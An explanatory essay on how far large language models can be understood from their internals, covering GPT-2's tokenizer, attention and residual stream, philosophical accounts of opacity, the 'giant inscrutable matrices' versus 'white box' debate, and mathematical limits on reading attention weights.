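# How transparent large language models are: readable tokens, attention maps and the meaning of "inscrutable"

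## What can be read directly from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeating that step. Software around the model picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and what it computes depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights.

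Anyone who has a language model's weights can read every number in the file and every number the program computes from them. In that sense the model is not a black box, though people often call it one. Whether reading these numbers amounts to understanding the model is a separate question, which is easier to discuss after following one short text from input to output.

### From text to vectors

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is far smaller than current models, but its weights are public and its design resembles its successors'. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page that runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser and displays the intermediate values. It uses the text "Data visualization empowers" as an example.

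The model receives numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, characters or symbols, and then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list of 50,257. "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995. Most spaces are part of a token (the word "the" with a space in front is 262). The cuts have little to do with meaning, so the number 127 is one token, while 677 is two.

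The list comes from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a body of text, gives that pair its own symbol, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string "aaabdaaabac". Replacing "aa" with Z, then "ab" with Y, then "ZY" with X shortens it from eleven symbols to five, "XdXac". The finished tokenizer is about as transparent as any part of the system, because it is little more than an ordered list of such replacements, and anyone can look up why it splits 677.

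Each token number then picks out one row of a large table, and this row is the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version and the one discussed from here on, a row holds 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text, to preserve word order. Anyone can print the row for "Data", but its 768 numbers have no labels.

### What the layers add

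From here on there is one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and it passes through 12 layers. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the residual stream vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus every update so far. The parts of the model affect one another only through the residual stream.

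The attention output is the one place where information moves between token positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including $i$, and turns the results into shares:

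$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length, which would make training harder, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The shares $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and a last matrix converts the sum into an update to the residual stream. (The matching and the copying use separate parts of the head, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.)

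Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head therefore adds together 0.67 of the first value vector, 0.24 of the second and 0.09 of the third. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. No finite score gives a weight of exactly zero.

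That last property is one reason to distrust the word "attention". The online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) calls the name at best a joke, because human attention is selective, whereas this operation gives some weight to everything available. Statisticians have known the same kind of weighted average since 1964 as kernel smoothing.

The feed-forward layer comes after the attention heads and works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector, or neuron, compares the residual stream with a stored pattern and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. The layer then multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds it to the residual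 stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer.

After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, the one for "powers", by a final matrix to get one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, as in the attention formula, to get probabilities that sum to 1. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten these probabilities before the software draws the next token at random, so the same prompt may get different continuations from the same scores.

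The input to the final matrix is a sum, so each token's score can be split in the same way. Ferrando and colleagues write each score as the sum of one contribution from every head, one from every feed-forward layer and one from the original embedding. This split is exact only if the analyst keeps the scale from that particular run, because the model also rescales its vectors. A researcher can therefore state how far head 5 of layer 9 directly raised or lowered the score of any predicted token. The split leaves out indirect effects, where one head changes what a later head computes.

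### What a researcher can record

Researchers collect these numbers with hooks, small functions that copy a result at a chosen point while the model runs. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes several software libraries for this, including TransformerLens, a version of the transformer with built-in hook points. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents NNsight, a tool that gives access to the input and output of every module in an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. Hooks can also overwrite values. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses them to zero, scale, replace or add noise to chosen activations without changing the weights.

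GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens. For a text of 1,000, simple multiplication gives the size of the record:

| What the researcher records | Amount for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 integers |
| Attention maps of all heads | about 72 million weights |
| Residual stream at the start and after each layer | about 10 million numbers |
| Neuron activations | about 37 million numbers |
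| Output probabilities at every position | about 50 million numbers |

Hooks can also record queries, keys and values, which would add more numbers to the table. Every number in the table is one the model computed, not an estimate of what it did. Recording these numbers requires the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed even the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), and outsiders can record far less of such models.

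The numbers in the record are unlabelled, and some of them mean little individually. The notebook on attention gives a short proof of this for the model's weights. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k$, so rotating all of a head's queries and keys together would leave every attention weight unchanged. Two files with different numbers can therefore make identical predictions. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out such rotations for neurons, and Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason why single neurons are more likely to be meaningful by themselves.

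Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, usually spread over many neurons, that researchers take to stand for one property of the text, such as its being in French. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations. It learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Features therefore can't be read directly from the model as neuron activations can. They depend on a second network that reproduces the activations only approximately, and someone still has to work out what each feature stands for.

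### Why the record is not yet an explanation

Attention maps are probably the most inviting part of the record because they look readable: each is a grid with the words of the text along both sides. GPT-2 small produces 144 of them, one for each of the 12 heads in its 12 layers. In each head, a token has one attention weight for itself and one for every earlier token, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 500,500 weights per head and about 72 million across the model. Reading one per second without sleep would take more than two years, and that is for one text in a small, old model. The reader would learn how large a share of each value vector went into each sum, but not what the vectors carried or whether any later layer used it.

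Ordinary software can also produce enormous records, which programmers routinely read by relating them to the source code. In a payroll program, for example, somebody named a variable "overtime rate" and multiplied it by the hours worked for a reason. Even in a baffling old program, somebody had a purpose for each line. People also wrote GPT-2's fairly short code, but it contains only the steps described above: look up a vector, take weighted averages, add. The code would be the same if the weights were random and the output gibberish.

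A language model's weights determine whether it works or produces gibberish, and nobody wrote them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word in snippets from a huge collection of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing a tomato plant, where the gardener waters and weeds but still has no idea how the plant works.

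With the code and weights, anyone with enough patience could calculate the right probabilities for any prompt by hand, but this predicts the model's behaviour only by running the model. People usually want an explanation that is much shorter than the computation and lets them predict how the model will respond to prompts they have not tried. In Quanta Magazine's judgement, the raw numbers do not help with that.

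General facts about this type of program do not fill the gap either. The notebook on attention points out that a language model with a fixed maximum input is a finite-order Markov model, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on a limited number of preceding tokens. This is correct, but Markov models of language are very old, and the description doesn't explain why current systems are so much more capable than the earlier ones.

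So an explanation has to select what to include, and it can select wrongly without anyone noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

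An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words as the supposed grounds for its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, since they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how reasonable it seems, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

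*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* lists some degree of interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg would say that this claim needs testing. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so they want researchers to measure how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than require it to be perfect.

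Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they use indirect tests because a model's decision-making process "is not directly observable". The results of these tests can change with the task and the model. Hooks can copy every number in the model, but this record of the arithmetic doesn't include what the arithmetic accomplishes, which is what an explanation describes.

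## What "opaque" and "inscrutable" mean

People who call language models opaque mean that something is missing from this kind of record, but they don't agree on what. To compare their definitions, suppose a researcher runs an open-weight model on her own computer and asks it, "Is 677 a prime number? Answer yes or no." The model answers "Yes", which is correct. She has saved every attention weight and activation from the run, but she still can't tell whether the model tested 677 for divisors, reproduced part of a list of primes from its training text, or tends to say "Yes" about odd numbers that end in 7.

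### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers usually start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they have too many steps for any person or group to follow. A language model is no easier to follow. In GPT-2 small, the last step alone, which uses a matrix to score the possible next tokens, takes about 39 million multiplications per prediction.

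But it isn't clear whether single multiplications are relevant elements, because Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another would drop as trivial, and most of the 39 million multiplications may be trivial in that way. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Similarly, the researcher can look up any number in her saved run, but she doesn't know which numbers, if any, amount to a test for divisors.

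*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) makes the missing part of the definition, relevance, more precise. An element is relevant to a person if she can cite it to explain the output or another element, so relevance depends on who is asking and why. In Zednik's example, a program estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. A bank teller needs to know what to type into each field and which output to pass on, while a software engineer needs to know about the internal variables that connect the inputs to the output. For many people, the weights are not the kind of element they need. Zednik points out that developers usually have the weights already and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

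In the prime number case, a pupil checking her homework needs to know whether "Yes" is right, and an engineer who wants fewer wrong answers about other numbers needs to know what the model does with digits. Neither can get that directly from the saved activations.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to attempts to break networks into meaningful parts. The number of features a sparse autoencoder produces depends on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set of features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one. A division of the network that helps someone control its outputs may differ from one that helps her detect deception. A specific claim about what the model did, such as that it tested 677 for divisors, is still true or false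 regardless of who is asking.

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale on which they operate. The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity and that her third category is a variant of Humphreys's idea. The objection is fair, but the classification is useful because each cause has a different remedy. A researcher can get past most of the secrecy by downloading the weights, though the developer may still withhold the training data. A machine learning course can provide the technical training, which leaves only the third cause.

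COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is roughly the reverse case. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe it as a black box because its owner restricts access, although its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand. Publication might well be enough to make COMPAS transparent, but it can't do the same for an open-weight language model, which is already public.

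### Knowing the run without knowing the rules

Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the rules a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how its code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of how that code ran on particular hardware and data. The researcher has nearly complete run transparency for her one prompt. She lacks algorithmic transparency because she doesn't know what rule led from "677" to "Yes". She also lacks structural transparency, since she can't say how the weights carry out a rule she doesn't know.

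In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes how their program checked 1,834 cases during more than a month of continuous computing, which is far too much for a person to check by hand. Yet Appel and Haken knew the rules the program followed. They could in principle say at any moment which case it was on and how far the colouring had got, since it did what they would have done, only faster. The researcher studying a language model is in nearly the opposite position, because she can save the whole run but does not know the rules.

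This is how Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, can call neural networks "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense and also "largely semantically unintelligible". In general, nobody can say what the weights mean in terms of the subject matter. Duede contrasts them with a simple linear model:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

In a linear regression where $x_1$ is a person's height in centimetres and $y$ is their weight, $\beta_1$ is the change in predicted weight for each extra centimetre when the other variables stay fixed. Every symbol can be interpreted in this way, except perhaps the error term $\varepsilon$. Duede (2023) explains in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that a neural network's inputs and outputs can also be interpreted this way, but the layers between them generally cannot. Duede and Davey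 describe access to the weights as transparency in a "numerically trivial sense".

Duede (2022) also makes the stronger claim that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the network develops it autonomously during training. That doesn't follow, because nobody designed the circulation of the blood either, and physiologists worked it out. Without a designer, there are no plans to consult, which makes the work harder. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether they can recover a network's algorithm.

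Some apparent disagreements in this literature arise because writers use "algorithm" in different senses. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, say that the algorithm by which a language model turns input into output is well defined, as a series of matrix multiplications. They mean the arithmetic, which is the same for every prompt. Duede says that the algorithm is unknown, meaning the learned procedure, such as whatever the model does to decide whether a number is prime. Keller and Eisenmann agree that this learned procedure is hard to understand.

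"Algorithmic transparency" causes even more confusion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) treats it as a property of the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep learning, so Lipton says it lacks algorithmic transparency. Duede and Davey say that the training of a neural network is algorithmically transparent, because people know every step and students program the steps themselves in a first course. These views are compatible, because people can know the steps without being able to prove in advance that they will work.

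Boge (2022), in Doboszewski and Elder's summary, separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. A log of every adjustment to every weight would record how the model came to answer "Yes" about 677, but not whether the weights now contain anything like the concept of a prime number.

Lipton has two further tests for the trained model itself. The first, simulatability, is whether a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The language model fails this test, but so does a linear model with enough variables, so Lipton rejects the common view that linear models are interpretable by nature. The second, decomposability, is whether each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The language model passes fairly well on the words of the prompt but fails on its weights. Lipton warns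 that intuitive weights can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Lipton distinguishes all of this from post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information without necessarily showing how the model works. The researcher could ask the model to explain its answer, and it might write that no prime up to 23 divides 677. That explanation is true and plausible, but it may not be faithful to what the model computed. Lipton observes that people also explain their decisions without describing what happened in their brains.

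### Rules that can be stated but make no sense

Suppose, though, that the research succeeds, and the researcher learns that the model outputs "Yes" whenever the number's last token is on a certain list of forty tokens. This rule is short, but it is a very odd way to identify primes, and she would want to know where it came from.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish inscrutable rules from nonintuitive ones. Rules are inscrutable if they are too complex for people to inspect and understand, and nonintuitive if people can state them but they make no sense. Tools for looking inside a model can help with inscrutable rules but may not help with nonintuitive ones, because the explanation may lie outside the model.

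Lipton describes a medical case of this kind, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was accurate because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, and fewer of them died. It is easy to state but sounds absurd without that explanation, which nobody could have learned from the model's weights because it depended on how the hospital treated its patients.

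### Does an explanation have to be short?

An explanation could also be too long for anyone to take in, even if every rule in it made sense. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue that meaningful understanding has, at least so far, required a compact description. Practitioners understand the short code that trains a network, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

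Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can be unbeatable by following just three rules. Nobody knows how many rules perfect play at Go would need, and any short list would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be as hard to reduce to a few rules as Go, or harder, because so much of what people know consists of particular facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. Even for networks that only classify images, they report that compression had not readily got below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that humans could not understand the compressed versions either.

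Temperature and pressure summarise a gas without describing single atoms, which offers some hope of summarising other complex systems. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy is misleading for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, while each brain cell may be unique and may be affected by events as far back as birth. The units of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

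The argument is convincing about a whole model but less so about a single answer. A short test for whether 677 is prime is to divide it by the nine primes from 2 to 23. If none goes in exactly, it is prime. If the model does something like this, its answer has a short explanation, even if a full account of its knowledge of balloons would be long. Training sometimes leads to compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes "grokking", in which a network that seemed only to have memorised its training examples abruptly starts to do well on new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time. The researcher would have to find out whether anything like this happened for primes in her model.

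Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone will ever understand a large trained network, and suggest that someone might try to prove that it's impossible. Their test of success is demanding, since it requires a description that programmers could use to write a powerful network directly, without training it. Nobody understands a current language model by that standard.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices" and "white boxes"

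Writers on AI risk have argued about these words because they draw practical conclusions from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, helped popularize the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" for the blocks of weights inside neural networks. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 LessWrong forum post, says that he and others have stated or strongly implied that developers should look for a kind of AI that is easier to interpret, and argues that there probably isn't one.

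Part of this disagreement is about what "inscrutable" means. The post accepts that the raw weights are completely unintelligible, but objects to calling the matrices themselves "inscrutable", on the grounds that confusion is a fact about the people looking at them. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's astronomical tables inscrutable, but Kepler used them to find his laws of planetary motion. Both sides agree that nobody understands the weights now. Calling them inscrutable in the sense that nobody ever could understand them is a prediction, and Kepler's success is a reason to be wary of it. But that is only one case, and planetary orbits turned out to have a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording worry that a network's knowledge may not have one.

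The disagreement about alternatives is real. The post points out that, after long periods of both evolution and engineering, general intelligence has so far come only from huge numbers of simple connected units. Among systems of that type, matrices may be the easiest to study, because all the operations happen in a fixed order and anyone can copy the file of weights. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of one connection in living tissue could take an enormous amount of work.

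The post also argues that matrices aren't the reason language models are hard to interpret. Any system that predicted human writing equally well would need to store an enormous amount about the world, which would be hard to understand in any form. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's reasoning about balloons. The post seems right about the amount of material, but form matters too. An encyclopedia also contains an enormous amount, but its headings make it easier to understand.

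Evidence for easier alternatives comes mostly from narrower tasks. Doboszewski and Elder cite Cynthia Rudin (2019), who argues that developers can generally build models that are interpretable from the start and about as accurate as opaque ones. This takes some extra work, because they have to build expert knowledge of the subject into the model. That may be feasible for a program that predicts reoffending, but it is much harder to see who the experts would be, or when they would finish, for a program that has to continue any text on any subject. So Rudin could be right about programs used in courts and the LessWrong post right about language models. The post acknowledges that its historical argument doesn't prove that nobody will find a better design, and that the lack of an alternative doesn't make the matrices easier to understand.

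The post lists several signs of progress: small networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered, single neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and an edit that made a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. It takes successful control as evidence of understanding, since understanding should enable control. That inference is weaker than the one from understanding to control, because a person can find the switch that turns off a light without knowing anything about the wiring.

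Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made control central to their case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), where they called AIs "white boxes". In white-box software testing, the tester can see the program's internals. Developers can read and change every weight in a model, and training uses that access, whereas nobody can adjust a child's brain connection by connection. These facts are not in dispute, but access has not yet produced a settled science. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field that studies models' internal workings "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on an overall framework. A model can be both a white box in the software-testing sense and opaque in Humphreys's sense.

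In a reply to Pope and Belrose that same year, Steven Byrnes proposed that everyone stop saying "black box" and "white box" and say what they mean instead. People on both sides could then accept that a satisfying explanation of why a model produced one word rather than another might take years of work, and that researchers can do things to a model that they can't do to a brain.

This resolves the dispute over words but not the one over control. The researcher could keep training her model until it answered "Yes" about 677 every time, without needing to know why it first answered as it did. But the new training might also make it say "Yes" about 687, which is 3 times 229. She would have to test it to find out, and she can't test every number. How far access and testing can make up for missing understanding depends on how well a model's behaviour on the tested cases carries over to the rest,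 which no definition of "white box" can settle.

### Relying on a model without understanding it

Philosophers who hold a view called computational reliabilism think that people can often trust a method without understanding it. People have long relied on microscopes, for example, without knowing much optics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, hold that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

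Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view for the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Many different images would fit its sparse data, so the astronomers process the data with several algorithms and compare the results. They trust the ring around the black hole because it appears under most methods and settings, but they don't trust the bright spots on the ring, whose positions depend on the method. Doboszewski and Elder argue that an opaque neural network could join such a set of methods, provided that the others supply independent checks. In that setting, they see little need to make the network explainable.

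They are more worried about the simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None of these simulations passes all eleven observational tests, and scientists cannot confidently say which assumptions account for the successes and failures. A neural network trained on the simulations would have the same problem. This is another sense of opacity, and it affects programs whose physical assumptions scientists chose themselves.

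Critics of reliabilism do not think a good record is enough. David Watson (2022) asks how anyone can be sure a model is right without knowing why it makes its predictions. Duede (2022) accepts that success on held-out test data gives some support to a network's outputs, but says this usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. He also says that nobody has yet established another basis for trust that avoids the network's internal logic. The pneumonia model, for example, made accurate predictions for patients under the existing treatment. If a hospital had used those predictions to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the predictions would have stopped being true. More test data from the same hospital would not have exposed this danger.

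Duede's solution is to use opaque networks to find ideas and to justify those ideas by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, so some link very probably existed. The mathematicians then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, which narrowed the search to three geometric quantities. They used these to form a conjecture, and the case for it did not depend on the network.

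Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never been wrong about whether a graph is four-colourable. Its users would be justified in believing it in the same way as people who believe a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. In Duede and Davey's view, these users would have good evidence but not mathematical knowledge. They would have that knowledge if the network also output a proof and a transparent proof-checking program accepted it, even if no human could read the whole proof.

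The researcher can check the model's answer about 677 herself. The nine divisions take a couple of minutes and leave her certain of the answer, though the model is as opaque as before. Someone who asks the same model to summarise a contract can only check the summary by reading the contract. Otherwise she has to rely on the model's record, which supports trust only within some range of conditions. Scientists can say roughly what that range is for a telescope or a knot classifier. But a language model accepts any text, and unless we know what it does with the text, it is hard to say which past successes resemble the case at hand.

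## What the mathematics of attention guarantees

The record of a model's run contains every number an attention head computed, but not how those numbers depend on one another, which algebra can partly show. Some mathematical results about attention are exact and useful, while others limit what anyone can infer from attention weights, attribution scores or circuits.

### Splitting a head into two circuits

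One part of an attention head determines where it reads, and another determines what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this division is exact.

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. The head multiplies it by a matrix $W_V$ to get the value vector, adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights, and multiplies the sum by another matrix, $W_O$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so

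$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit. It converts whatever stands at position $j$ into the update the head would write if it read only from there. The queries and keys come from two more matrices, $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$, and their dot product is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

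where $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the QK circuit. Real programs never compute these two products because it would be very slow, but they are better objects to study than the four original matrices. For example, rotating all of a head's queries and keys together changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but not $W_{QK}$.

If a researcher saves the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from one run and reuses them after changing the residual stream vectors, a head's output is linear in those vectors. If $x_j$ is a sum of ten pieces, what the head copies from $x_j$ is the sum of what it would copy from each piece alone. In a model with attention heads but no feed-forward layers, fixing every head's weights also makes the final scores linear in the input tokens.

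Elhage and colleagues applied this to toy models of that kind, which also left out biases and normalisation. In a model with one layer, they could multiply each circuit by the embedding table and the final matrix to get two tables indexed by tokens. One lists how strongly each token makes the head read from each earlier token, and the other lists how much each token, when read, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The tables can be used to predict mistakes. If one head makes "keep … in" more likely to continue with "mind", and "keep … at" with "bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what the head copies depends only on "keep".

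With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of this model to understanding a large database: no mystery remains about how it works, but nobody can hold it all in their head. The model has only one layer and leaves out feed-forward neurons, which they had found much harder to understand.

### Splitting the attention score into pairs

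The formula for the score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and the other way round. If the vector at the reading position is a sum of components $u_a$, and the vector at the position it reads from is a sum of components $w_b$, then

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_b$$

Each attention score is a sum with one term for every pair of components, one from each of the two tokens being compared. Leaving biases aside, the input to a head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small is the sum of a token embedding, a position vector, and the outputs of 60 earlier heads and 5 feed-forward layers. That makes 67 components for each token and 4,489 terms per score, and a researcher can compute all the terms and sort them by size.

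The terms always add up to the attention score, however the vectors are split into components, but whether the terms mean anything to a person depends on the components. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses features from a sparse autoencoder, along with a bias and the autoencoder's reconstruction error, to study what real heads respond to.

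Softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, complicates this. Because only the differences between scores matter, a term that adds 10 to every position's score may top the sorted list but have no effect on the weights. A term's effect also depends on the other scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 1 to the highest raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.84, while adding 1 to the lowest raises its weight from 0.09 to 0.21. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the scores rather than the attention pattern itself, and that explaining why a head read from one position may require explaining why it did not read from the others.

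GPT-2 also normalises each vector before a head reads it, dividing it by a measure of its own spread, so this sum, like the split of the final scores, is exact only if the researcher keeps the scale from the recorded run. The scale depends on all the components, so removing one changes the scale and every other term. Subtracting a component's term from the recorded score therefore only approximates the score the model would have computed without that component.

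Many newer models also use rotary position encoding. Instead of adding a position vector at the start, as GPT-2 does, they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The two rotations partly cancel, leaving a rotation $R_{j-i}$ that depends only on the distance between the positions:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

For any given distance, the attention score is still bilinear, so it can still be expanded into pairs of components. However, the head now has a different QK circuit for each distance, and some positional information is no longer in the residual stream, where the components come from.

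### Different weights with the same output

Knowing a head's output is usually not enough to work out its attention weights. Suppose a head reads from three tokens, A, B and C, with value vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. With attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it computes

$$0.4\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 it also gets $(0.5, 0.5)$. An attention map of the first case would show A and B sharing most of the weight, and a map of the second would show C with most of it. Everything later in the model receives the same vector in both cases.

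This example works because C lies halfway between A and B, so moving equal amounts of weight from A and B to C leaves the output unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that long texts always allow such changes. To produce a given output, the weights must satisfy one equation for each number in the value vector, plus one more because they sum to 1. If the head reads from more positions than there are equations, the weights can change without changing the output. Since no weight is exactly zero, a small enough change keeps them all positive. Value vectors in GPT-2 small have 64 numbers, so other weights with the same output must exist whenever a head reads from more than 65 positions. At 1,000 positions, the weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions. If a head puts almost all its weight on one token, though, the possible changes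 may be very small.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to one third each. In BERT, an older Google model in which every token can read from every other, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and grew less alike as texts got longer. In raw attention, middle layers appeared to put a lot of weight on the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can include negative numbers, which are hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are positive and sum to 1.

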